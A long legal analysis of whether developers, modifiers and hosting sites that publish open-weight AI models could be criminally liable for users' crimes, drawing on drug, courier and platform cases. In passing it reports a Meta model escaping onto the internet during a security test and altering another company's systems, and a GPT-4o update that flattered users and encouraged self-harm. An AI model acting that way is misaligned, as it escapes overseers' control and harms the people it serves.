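# What criminal cases against platform operators imply for the liability of open-weight model distributors

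## Releasing model weights and the criminal law of helping others

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all published such models. People use them to do research, write software, take medical notes and work in languages that large companies neglect. Some people use them to commit crimes. A user who commits fraud with a model's help is guilty of fraud, but it is much less clear whether the company that published the model, a person who altered it or the website that served the file can also be guilty.

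The nearest precedents are the cases that prosecutors in the United States and Europe have brought since the early 2010s against people who ran online drug markets, messaging apps, encrypted-phone networks and cryptocurrency mixers, which pool many people's coins so that outsiders cannot easily trace them. Most of those defendants ran a service from day to day and could have shut it down, whereas a developer that publishes weights distributes a file it cannot take back.

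### What a developer gives up

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and large enough computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a scale of access. At one end, a company keeps the model entirely to itself. It can instead let the public use the model through an app, let customers' programs send requests to its servers, or let those customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. At the other end, the company publishes the weights, alone or with the training data and code. Most models called "open source" come without the data and training code, and some carry licences that restrict their use, so "open-weight" is the more accurate name.

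When a company keeps a model on its own servers, customers never hold a copy, and the company can monitor and filter traffic, close accounts, fix faults and shut the model down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

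Nobody can do that to published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but copies already downloaded would have kept working. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model.

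Developers of open-weight models accept this description. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI call such releases "one-directional" in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They add that the developer can no longer observe what people do with the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Prosecutors could cite this admission, since a company that has put it in writing can hardly claim later that it did not understand the risk. But the defence could also cite it, since a developer that cannot see how people use its model will seldom know of a particular crime before it happens.

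Safeguards do not reliably survive release either. Some are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a person running the model themselves can leave them off. Others come from training the model to decline harmful requests, and AISI reports that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious. Tse and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A modified model (a published model that someone else has trained further or altered) may therefore have lost its refusals by accident.

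Most of the remaining precautions come before publication. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, try to misuse its own model, or release it first to a small group and wait. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may remove some useful abilities. So if a court has to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, most of the evidence will date from before the release.

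None of this makes publishing weights suspicious. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data anywhere, and some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights. The growing capability of published models is a harder issue. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 did about as well on its hacking tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not match the much larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

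### Who handles a model on its way to a crime

The developer trains a model and publishes its weights. A modifier may download the model, change it and publish the result under a new name. A hosting site stores both versions and lets anyone download them, and a user runs one of them. The developer, the modifier and the hosting site are all weight distributors, since each makes weights public. Several modifiers in different countries may change a model in turn, and Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains make it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm.

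Hosting sites, unlike developers, can still remove a released model from the place where most people look for it. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a real barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined people, who can find a copy elsewhere. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. Yet Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards. In early October the site took down one that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Others with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer when asked why.

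Lawyers' existing categories fit this chain badly. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, separates creators, who build or fine-tune a model, from operators, who also run it for the public through their own interface, and integrators, who put someone else's model into their own service. It places the risk of liability for other people's crimes mainly on operators and integrators, since they may be able to see what users do and have some control over it. A company that only publishes weights is just a creator, as is a modifier, and a hosting site that only stores files fits none of the three categories.

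### The guilty act and the guilty mind

With rare exceptions, prosecutors must prove both a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a blameworthy state of mind (*mens rea*). Publishing a file is easy to prove, so the dispute over distributors of model weights is mostly about their state of mind.

A locksmith sells lock-picks to a man who then burgles a house. The locksmith acts with purpose if he wants the burglary to succeed, perhaps because he will get a share. He acts with knowledge if the customer has told him which house he plans to burgle and the locksmith sells at the usual price without caring what follows. He acts recklessly, consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk, if picks from his shop keep turning up at break-ins and he realises that this buyer may well be another burglar but sells anyway. If he is already fairly sure what the picks are for and cuts the customer off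 when he starts to explain, he is wilfully blind, and a court can treat him as though he had known.

The burglar, who commits the crime, is the principal. The locksmith can be guilty of the same burglary as an accomplice, which American statutes call aiding and abetting. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said this requires an affirmative act in furtherance of the offence and the intent to facilitate it. According to Just Security, the case law means that the helper must have the purpose of making the crime succeed, and knowledge alone is not enough. Because defendants rarely state their purpose, juries infer it from conduct, such as how closely the help fitted the crime, whether honest customers got the same service, and whether the business had adapted to serve criminals.

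Conspiracy is a separate offence, which consists of knowingly joining an agreement to commit a crime with the intent that someone carry it out. A developer who has never had any contact with the people who download its model would be unlikely to qualify, but someone who modifies the model and takes orders from a ransomware gang clearly would.

Prosecutors can also charge the distributor as a principal for its own conduct, regardless of the user's guilt, under an offence that requires only recklessness, such as some forms of homicide. They would not have to prove that the distributor wanted anyone to come to harm, but they would have to prove that the release caused the death or injury. Companies can be prosecuted as well as individuals. In a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is liable for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their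 jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

These are American definitions. European courts sometimes distinguish knowing from wanting differently, so the same release could be lawful in one country and criminal in another.

In a criminal case the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and can ask for prison. In a civil case an injured person sues, usually for money, has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can often win by proving carelessness. A civil claim for aiding someone else's wrong can still be hard to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies under a federal anti-terrorism statute, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms. The Supreme Court ruled against the relatives. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing",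 and held that providing a generic service that bad actors also used did not meet that test. The ruling concerns one civil statute, but a prosecutor whose case was no stronger than those plaintiffs' case would be in a weak position.

Some defendants never have to argue about their state of mind because a safe harbour protects them. A safe harbour is a rule that shields an intermediary from liability for what its users do or post, usually on conditions such as removing illegal material after a complaint. A hosting site is a more obvious candidate than a developer, because a developer's model is its own product and not something a user posted.

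### Three releases

A limited search found no prosecution of a developer for publishing general-purpose weights. It covered two news queries and one general web query, all in English, but no court records, so it could have missed an obscure case. Most results concerned users charged over abuse images they had made with AI, or the smuggling of servers. The closest match was a Florida investigation that Jones Walker, an American law firm, described in the first half of 2026 as a test of how far AI developers are liable. The firm expected it to raise questions of compelled surveillance, content moderation and duties to report users, all of which presuppose that the company can see what its users do.

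Without a decided case, three invented releases can stand in for one.

In release A, a company publishes a capable general-purpose model. It has filtered the training data, trained the model to decline criminal requests, and tested it for dangerous abilities, including after deliberate attempts to undo its refusals. The company knows that someone will strip out those refusals, but it has had no report of any crime. Z.AI came close to this with its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

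Release B comes from the same company some months later. By then, the police and a security firm have sent the company credible, detailed reports that criminals are using the model from release A in ransomware attacks on hospitals. The company reads the reports and publishes the successor model as planned, without adding safeguards or other precautions. These reports are far more specific than the warnings that circulate in the industry. When GLM-5.3 appeared, for instance, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, but he was a competitor describing a whole class of models. The company knows the kind of crime and the kind of victim, but it does not know who will carry out the next attack and earns nothing from it. Its state of mind may be recklessness, and is arguably knowledge that more attacks will follow,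 but it is hard to call it purpose.

In release C, someone with no connection to the company takes the model from release A, trains its refusals away, uploads the result to a hosting site and advertises it for ransomware attacks. The advertisement matters more than the missing refusals, because many people with no criminal purpose want a model that answers everything. The developer of a tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Few would say that of a file advertised to extortionists. The modifier in release C is the easiest of these defendants to convict. The harder questions concern the company behind release A, which never dealt with the modifier, and the hosting site, especially if it received a complaint about the file and left it up.

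## Three views of what distributors should answer for

Few people would defend the modifier in release C. Opinions on releases A and B fall roughly into three groups. Some people regard weights as a neutral tool and would convict only a distributor who means to help criminals. Others think publishing the weights is itself wrong, because nobody can restrict the model afterwards. A third group doubts that courts can settle the matter by analogy with drug markets and messaging apps, and wants legislatures to write new rules. Most of these writers discuss regulation or civil lawsuits, so one often has to infer their views on criminal guilt.

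### Weights as a neutral tool

The closest thing to an official statement of this view concerns cryptocurrency. On 21 August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, acting head of the US Justice Department's Criminal Division, spoke at an industry summit in Jackson, Wyoming. A few weeks earlier a New York jury had convicted Roman Storm, who created the mixer Tornado Cash, of conspiracy. Just Security quotes Galeotti as saying that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He said developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for someone else's misuse. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (2025) quotes him as saying that when a third party breaks the law, prosecutors should charge that person and "not the well-intentioned developer". He applied the same test to open-source contributors, who he said commit no crime unless they specifically intend to assist one or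 join a conspiracy.

He also announced that the department would stop charging people who create decentralised trading platforms with unlicensed money transmission (Fallon, McNeily and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Official Addresses DeFi Platform Developer Liability Under Money Transmission Statute*). Galeotti called the law "technology neutral", and Just Security uses that phrase to apply his remarks to AI, since a trading protocol and a generative model both have many lawful uses and some unlawful ones. If that reading is right, federal prosecutors would not charge the company in release A, and probably would not charge the company in release B unless they found evidence that it wanted the attacks to succeed.

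The speech gives developers less protection than its best-known line suggests. Galeotti also promised to keep prosecuting people who knowingly commit crimes or aid and abet them, according to The Block's *Writing code without ill intent is not a crime*. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, objected that a policy of prosecutorial discretion is not a binding interpretation of the law and leaves the department plenty of room to find other charges, The Rage reported. A later administration can drop the policy, and it never bound state prosecutors or those in France and Germany.

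Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing system Drupal, makes the moral argument that the speech lacks. In *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 post on his site dri.es, he argues that control matters because it shows who could still have changed the outcome. If a swindler builds a fraudulent website with Drupal, the site's owner answers for the fraud. The Drupal project does not, because it has no say in what the site contains, but it does answer for how it handles reports of security flaws, since it decides that. By the same reasoning, a model's developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and a hosting site for the checks it runs on files and what it discloses about their origin. Whoever builds a product on the model answers for the permissions they give it, and users answer for deliberate misuse.

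Buytaert compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar is an awkward example for his side, because the bartender is liable for serving a customer he can see is drunk, whereas a developer that publishes weights has chosen a form of release that prevents it from seeing its users. Buytaert partly concedes the point. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". He would let a government block such a release given clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of sending people to another country's download site. As of July 2026, he had seen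 no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that line, though he thought it was only a matter of time. His test does not cover fraud or ordinary abuse.

Other defenders of open weights worry less about who deserves blame than about the harm a liability rule would do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply with almost any rule, whereas an open developer would face a liability it could not measure or manage. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) warned that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt open developers disproportionately. On this view, such liability would also hurt auditors who need the weights to find hidden faults, and the many people who adapt models for their own work. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers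 had shared about 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, extends the case to countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so for many governments a small downloaded model is the only one they can run and adapt themselves. Gomes argues that restricting such models moves demand to informal channels and unsupervised providers. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) make a commercial case in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They expect open tools to become the cornerstone of AI development by startups and researchers around the world. In the summer of 2026, an industry letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". ComplexDiscovery's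 *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories on an early version, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Buytaert later put the number above 230.

Open models increase demand for products that many of the signatories sell, such as Nvidia's chips, but the argument about cost does not depend on their motives. It counts against broad rules that would make every developer pay for every misuse, but has little bearing on a company that has read the police reports in release B. It also relies partly on the claim, made in an AI Frontiers article from August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. AISI's hacking tests of mid-2026 make that claim harder to sustain. The same article accepts restrictions on technology that is intentionally designed for unlawful use or has no other plausible use, which would cover the file in release C.

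### Publication as the culpable act

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School makes the most developed case for holding developers accountable at the moment of release. He writes that developers who publish weights in effect "irreversibly provide all of the model's capabilities" to the world. These include capabilities nobody has yet found, he argues, because the most effective ways to draw them out may emerge only once the model is public.

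He writes about tort, the law of civil wrongs, and prefers ordinary negligence to the special rules on defective products. Those rules apply to sales and commercial distribution, so they almost certainly wouldn't cover a developer that gives weights away with no commercial motive, and might or might not cover one that publishes free weights to gain a business advantage. Negligence covers both, since anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care, even if the risk is that a criminal will take advantage. Courts sometimes make exceptions for criminal misuse, but in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that the holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing with it.

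Ramakrishnan does not regard every open release as careless, and he favours negligence partly because it lets a court weigh the benefits of open weights, including for safety research. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado compares the claim that these benefits should rule out liability to charitable immunity, a doctrine under which courts once protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. Courts eventually rejected that doctrine, and Choi sees no reason to revive it for software.

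Carelessness that would lose a civil case will not usually support a conviction for a serious crime. According to Just Security, prosecutors could allege recklessness if a developer received repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model to bring about specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Just Security takes this pattern from a California case about a woman who ignored warnings about her dogs until they killed a neighbour, and considers the present risk to AI developers low. Release B comes fairly close to the pattern, because the company has been warned, though about the earlier model, and can still decline to publish the successor.

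Safety researchers have made it harder for a developer to plead ignorance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that developers of open-weight models work out before release which kinds of attacker might use them. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate, before training begins, how much more dangerous capability a model would have with its safeguards removed, and they cite evidence that this difference widens as models grow. A developer that follows this advice will have a written prediction of roughly what the modifier in release C could do. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, written by Stephen Casper and others and published in October 2026, examines how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, and investigators would look for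 those mistakes afterward.

Lawyers have begun to shift their attention in the same direction. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) examines German law on child abuse images that users generate. It is meant to help people who publish open-source software and researchers who publish models judge their legal risk while they are still designing the product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers may owe a duty of care to outsiders as well as customers. It also argues that a company that claims it can predict its model's benefits accurately should not be able to plead that the harms were impossible to predict.

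This view has two serious difficulties. Every developer of a capable model knows that somebody will misuse it. If that knowledge made publication criminal, release A would be a crime, and so would much ordinary commerce. Those who want to punish publication therefore have to specify how dangerous a capability, or how specific a warning, must be, and so far they have mostly described extreme cases. Ramakrishnan raises the second difficulty himself. If what a company learns in testing can later be used to convict it or to win a lawsuit against it, the company has a reason to test less and disclose less. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers some of this avoidance, but only where the company already believed that the danger was probably there.

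Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto does not find a case for full liability either in his economic model of AI providers whose product serves productive users, attackers and defenders. According to his abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensating victims weakens their defences and raises attackers' profits. With access to cybersecurity held fixed, he finds that partial liability can be justified for a monopoly provider, but full liability never is when the service is worth providing. His results apply only loosely to publishers of free files, because the providers in his model charge a price. They also concern compensation, and a prison sentence has other purposes.

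### New rules for a new kind of distributor

In the same speech Galeotti said that his department "will not use indictments as a lawmaking tool". Alston & Bird (2025) trace the phrase to an April 2025 memorandum by the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche. Taken seriously, this principle is an argument for legislation. Just Security expects that aggressive prosecutors may bring AI cases on weaker proof of intent, partly to set a precedent. A developer would then learn what the law required only from the jury's verdict, whereas a statute could set out the requirements in advance. Legislators could also fit a statute to what a weight distributor does, which is to test a model, publish it and perhaps receive complaints. The platform cases, by contrast, arose from running a service every day.

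The most detailed proposals concern the conditions for release. In *Beyond the Binary*, written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. AI Frontiers, by contrast, would presume powerful open models lawful until someone shows with confidence that they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Evidence about a new model is usually thin, so the choice of presumption would usually determine whether it can be released.

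*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter article by Özcan and colleagues, describes the present arrangement, in which companies judge for themselves whether to release a model, with no common standard to meet. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing. It deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available, and published it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Under the tiered system the article proposes, evaluators would assess the risk of open release at each level of capability, and more advanced models would face stricter conditions. Developers might eventually share some weights only with verified users for approved purposes, much as institutions restrict access to medical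 databases.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the American government to enforce something similar. The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for advanced models apparently leaves out open-weight models, which he calls short-sighted in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt the new model from the testing that the closed version needed. He would make the review mandatory, ban models that fail it, and enforce the ban through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run large models.

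MacCarthy considers the objection that users can strip an open model's safeguards, so criminals don't use the model that was tested. He replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too. That is true, but a company that hosts its own model has some chance of noticing and cutting the user off. OpenAI's procedure with gpt-oss answers the objection better, because the company tested the model in the condition a criminal would want it in. Another objection is that a ban cannot work once copies have spread. MacCarthy points to the laws against child abuse images, which remain in place even though offenders evade them. A ban would at least drive dangerous models out of ordinary commerce. He admits that foreign companies and servers are still an unsolved problem, for which he relies on cooperation with China. Khawam similarly concludes that export controls can still work after publication,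 but only at the right chokepoints.

Neither MacCarthy nor the shorter article by Özcan and colleagues drafts a criminal offence. They describe duties, and a legislature would have to decide what happens to a distributor that breaches them. It could also reward compliance, as Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, proposed with a safe harbour for open models tied to certification and testing. Support for some check before release extends well beyond these writers. AI Frontiers would accept mandatory outside evaluation and a documented release decision, and Ramakrishnan thinks regulation before release is urgent, partly because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. Supporters agree much less about what should happen to a developer that skips the check. Several US senators now want both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced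 models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Where the views part

Release B illustrates most of the disagreement. The company knows that criminals use its earlier model against hospitals, and it publishes a better one. If an accomplice must want the crime to succeed, the company's knowledge is only evidence of that intent. If knowing assistance is enough, a jury could convict, and the remaining dispute would be over how much the company had to know, since it did not know who would attack next.

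Everyone would punish a distributor who builds a tool for crime, but people disagree about how to recognise such a tool. Release C is an easy case because of its advertisement. If the modifier had uploaded the same file with no description, or had trained it on a collection of working ransomware and called it a research model, a court would have to infer the file's purpose from its design or from the people who download it. Prosecutors have relied on that kind of evidence against websites such as Backpage, but a developer of weights may have no record of its users.

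The two older positions differ on what a developer's loss of control implies. Under Buytaert's principle, a developer isn't responsible for what happens after publication, because it can no longer do anything about it. Those who think publication itself is the wrong blame the developer for choosing to give up that control. A rule that excused anyone without control would also encourage companies to keep as little as possible. Whether the law imposes a duty to act is a separate question that mainly concerns hosting sites, because they can still take a file down after a complaint, and ignoring one is their own decision.

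Legislatures would also have to specify whether a safe harbour protects only sites that store other people's files or also the developers who made those files, and what each must do to keep that protection.

The First Amendment may limit all of this. If publishing weights is speech, a licensing system faces a difficult constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Van Valkenburgh goes further than Galeotti did, arguing that the constitutional protection for merely publishing code does not depend on intent, so a developer would not have to show good motives to claim it.

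Prosecutors might also avoid accomplice law and charge the company in release B with an offence that requires only recklessness. That route is the greatest threat to the neutral-tool position, because proof of an innocent motive would no longer be a complete defence.

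## Is it enough to know that some users will commit crimes?

American courts usually say no. But they let juries treat knowledge as evidence of intent, and in 1943 that evidence helped convict a company whose employees had never met the criminal it supplied. Courts have drawn the line between these results in cases about grocers, drug wholesalers, couriers, gun makers and internet providers.

### Sugar and morphine

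In the late 1930s, dealers around Utica, New York, sold sugar, yeast and five-gallon cans that ended up at illegal stills. Prosecutors charged five of them and sixty-three other people with conspiring to break the liquor tax laws. A jury convicted the five, an appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). There was limited evidence that the sellers knew about the stills. Sugar sales had risen while the stills were running, and one grocer had refused a distiller credit because "your business is too risky". The Court accepted that a jury could find that some of the sellers knew where their goods were going, but held that this did not make them members of a conspiracy they did not know about.

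In *Falcone*, the Court declined to decide whether a seller who knew of the conspiracy would be guilty of joining or abetting it, and the government had not charged the sellers with aiding the distilling itself. The decision is therefore narrower than the rule people often cite it for, that a merchant may sell ordinary goods to known criminals.

The Supreme Court came closer to an answer in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Direct Sales was a registered drug wholesaler in Buffalo that took orders by post. One customer, Dr John Tate, practised in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. In the second half of 1939 the company sent Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses a day. Tate sold them to addicts and dealers.

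In 1936, the federal Bureau of Narcotics told Direct Sales that convicted doctors were using it as a source of supply. More than 1,350 wholesalers sold narcotics, yet about 27 per cent of the 204 convicted doctors bought from Direct Sales. The Bureau asked the company to stop listing morphine in lots of 5,000. The company stopped, but it kept offering lots of 500 and 1,000 at attractive discounts. When Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, it sent 1,000 and advised him by letter to order the other 100 separately. It enclosed a red sticker with the suggestion that he plan for future needs and use the discounts.

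The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. It first considered what the company knew. Anyone could buy sugar, but the law tightly restricted morphine, so an order that would be merely suspicious for sugar could be conclusive evidence of knowledge for morphine. The Court likened this to the difference between toy pistols or hunting rifles and machine guns, whose usual private buyers were gangsters. It then considered whether the company also meant to help, and found "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". Direct Sales had pushed the sales, and it made profits that it knew could come only from Tate's illegal trade.

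In a footnote limiting the ruling, the Court wrote that a seller who knows his buyer is a criminal may have "a fairly broad latitude of immunity" even for a long course of sales, as long as he merely acquiesces in the purchases and does not stimulate them.

Neither comparison fits model weights exactly. No American law makes a buyer fill in an official form before downloading a model, and most people use models lawfully, so in these respects weights are more like sugar. A model that can break into a hospital's network is more dangerous than sugar, but the hospital's own security staff may want it for the same ability. The bigger difference is in quantity, which was the best evidence against Direct Sales because the company could compare Tate's orders with what a country doctor needed. A developer cannot infer criminal use from downloads in this way, because a gang needs only one copy to attack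 as many victims as it likes.

### Taking part and merely supplying

In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court returned to what an accomplice must intend. During a marijuana sale in a park, the buyer punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired at him. Witnesses disagreed about who had fired, so prosecutors argued that Justus Rosemond was guilty of a gun offence either as the gunman or as the gunman's accomplice. The Court held that a person who takes an active part in a drug deal, knowing beforehand that a companion will carry a gun, intends an armed drug deal, even if he would have preferred the companion to leave the gun at home. Similarly, Justice Elena Kagan wrote, a getaway driver who argues for robbing a convenience store but goes along when the others choose a bank intends the bank robbery.

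Knowledge therefore weighs heavily against someone who has already joined a crime. A supplier is in a different position, as the Supreme Court noted in a footnote. The footnote described a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and expressed no view on what facts, if any, would show that such an owner had the necessary intent. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in part, observed that some of the Court's older cases required purpose while others seemed to accept knowledge. Lawyers commonly say that an accomplice must have purpose, and that is the safer reading. But the Court has never directly applied that requirement to a criminal defendant who sold a lawful product to someone he knew would misuse it, and a weight distributor resembles that defendant much more than it resembles Rosemond.

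Under *Rosemond*, an accomplice must also learn of the gun while he can still do something about it, most obviously by walking away. The Court vacated the judgment against Rosemond because the trial judge had not told the jury this. By the same principle, a police report about a model already in circulation comes too late to show that the developer intended to help when it published that model, but it could be evidence of intent if the developer later releases another.

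### FedEx and the online pharmacies

The prosecution of FedEx is the closest thing to a modern test of warnings. In July 2014 a federal grand jury in San Francisco indicted the company for conspiring to traffic in prescription drugs. FedEx had carried pills for two groups of online pharmacies whose customers got sedatives and sleeping tablets by filling in a questionnaire, without seeing a doctor.

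The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) summarised the allegations in *FedEx Indicted For Its Role In Distributing Controlled Substances And Prescription Drugs* (2014). Since at least 2004, officials from the DEA, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had told FedEx that illegal pharmacies were using its service. The ABA Journal's *FedEx is charged with shipping illegal prescription drugs* put the alleged warnings at six or more. Couriers in Kentucky, Tennessee and Virginia reported that customers stopped their trucks on the road, jumped aboard and demanded packages, or waited by the carload outside vacant houses. FedEx responded by holding the packages at its stations for collection. It also made online pharmacies get approval from its credit department, because the government kept closing such businesses, which left FedEx with unpaid bills. The indictment alleged that FedEx kept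 delivering for both groups even though its employees knew that the authorities had shut down affiliated pharmacies and convicted people who ran them.

On paper, the FedEx case resembled *Direct Sales*, but the prosecution failed. It involved dangerous drugs, official warnings, years of business and a company that adjusted its procedures instead of stopping. In March 2016 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed many of the charges against two of the three FedEx companies because prosecutors had obtained an extension of the time limit from the wrong subsidiary, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ dismisses last of the drug trafficking charges against FedEx* (2016). Breyer tried the remaining charges without a jury. He had already doubted whether the government could prove what he called the "essential ingredient", that FedEx knew the drugs were illegal and intended their illegal distribution. AJOT's *FedEx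 Beats U.S. Case Over Illegal Online Drug Shipments* (2016) reported that he told prosecutors to start with their evidence on that point. Four days into a trial that the court had expected to last seven weeks, prosecutors asked him to dismiss the remaining charges. He agreed and called FedEx "factually innocent".

The prosecutors never gave a reason for dropping the case. CBS News' *Feds Abruptly Drop FedEx Drug Trafficking Case* reports that two DEA officials who dealt regularly with FedEx had been ready to testify that they never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy. According to WNYC's *Justice Department Drops Charge That FedEx Shipped For Illegal Pharmacies*, Breyer also said that FedEx had repeatedly asked the DEA to name customers who were shipping illegal drugs so that it could drop them. The Justice Department's chief prosecutor in San Francisco told Reuters, in a story carried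 by the Lincoln Daily News, that the department then opened an internal review of what had gone wrong.

FedEx's victory binds no other court, since it produced no verdict and no appeal, only a judge's remarks about the evidence against one company. Some companies would also settle rather than fight, as UPS did in 2013 when it agreed to forfeit $40 million in payments from illicit online pharmacies in exchange for not being prosecuted. For a weight distributor, the useful point is the difference between being told that criminals use your service and being told which customers they are.

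### Three civil rulings on general knowledge

The Supreme Court has widened that gap in three civil cases since 2023. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the victim's relatives also argued that the companies' algorithms had recommended the Islamic State's posts and that the companies had done too little to remove them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor later wrote that the decision rested partly on the fact that the companies' systems treated the group's posts like everyone else's. The link between running the sites and this particular attack was also too remote to show that the companies had meant to help with it.

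Two years later the justices applied the same reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most such lawsuits, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had themselves broken the law. It alleged that they aided illegal sales by gun dealers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers assisted. The Court said Mexico therefore needed to allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", which it had not done.

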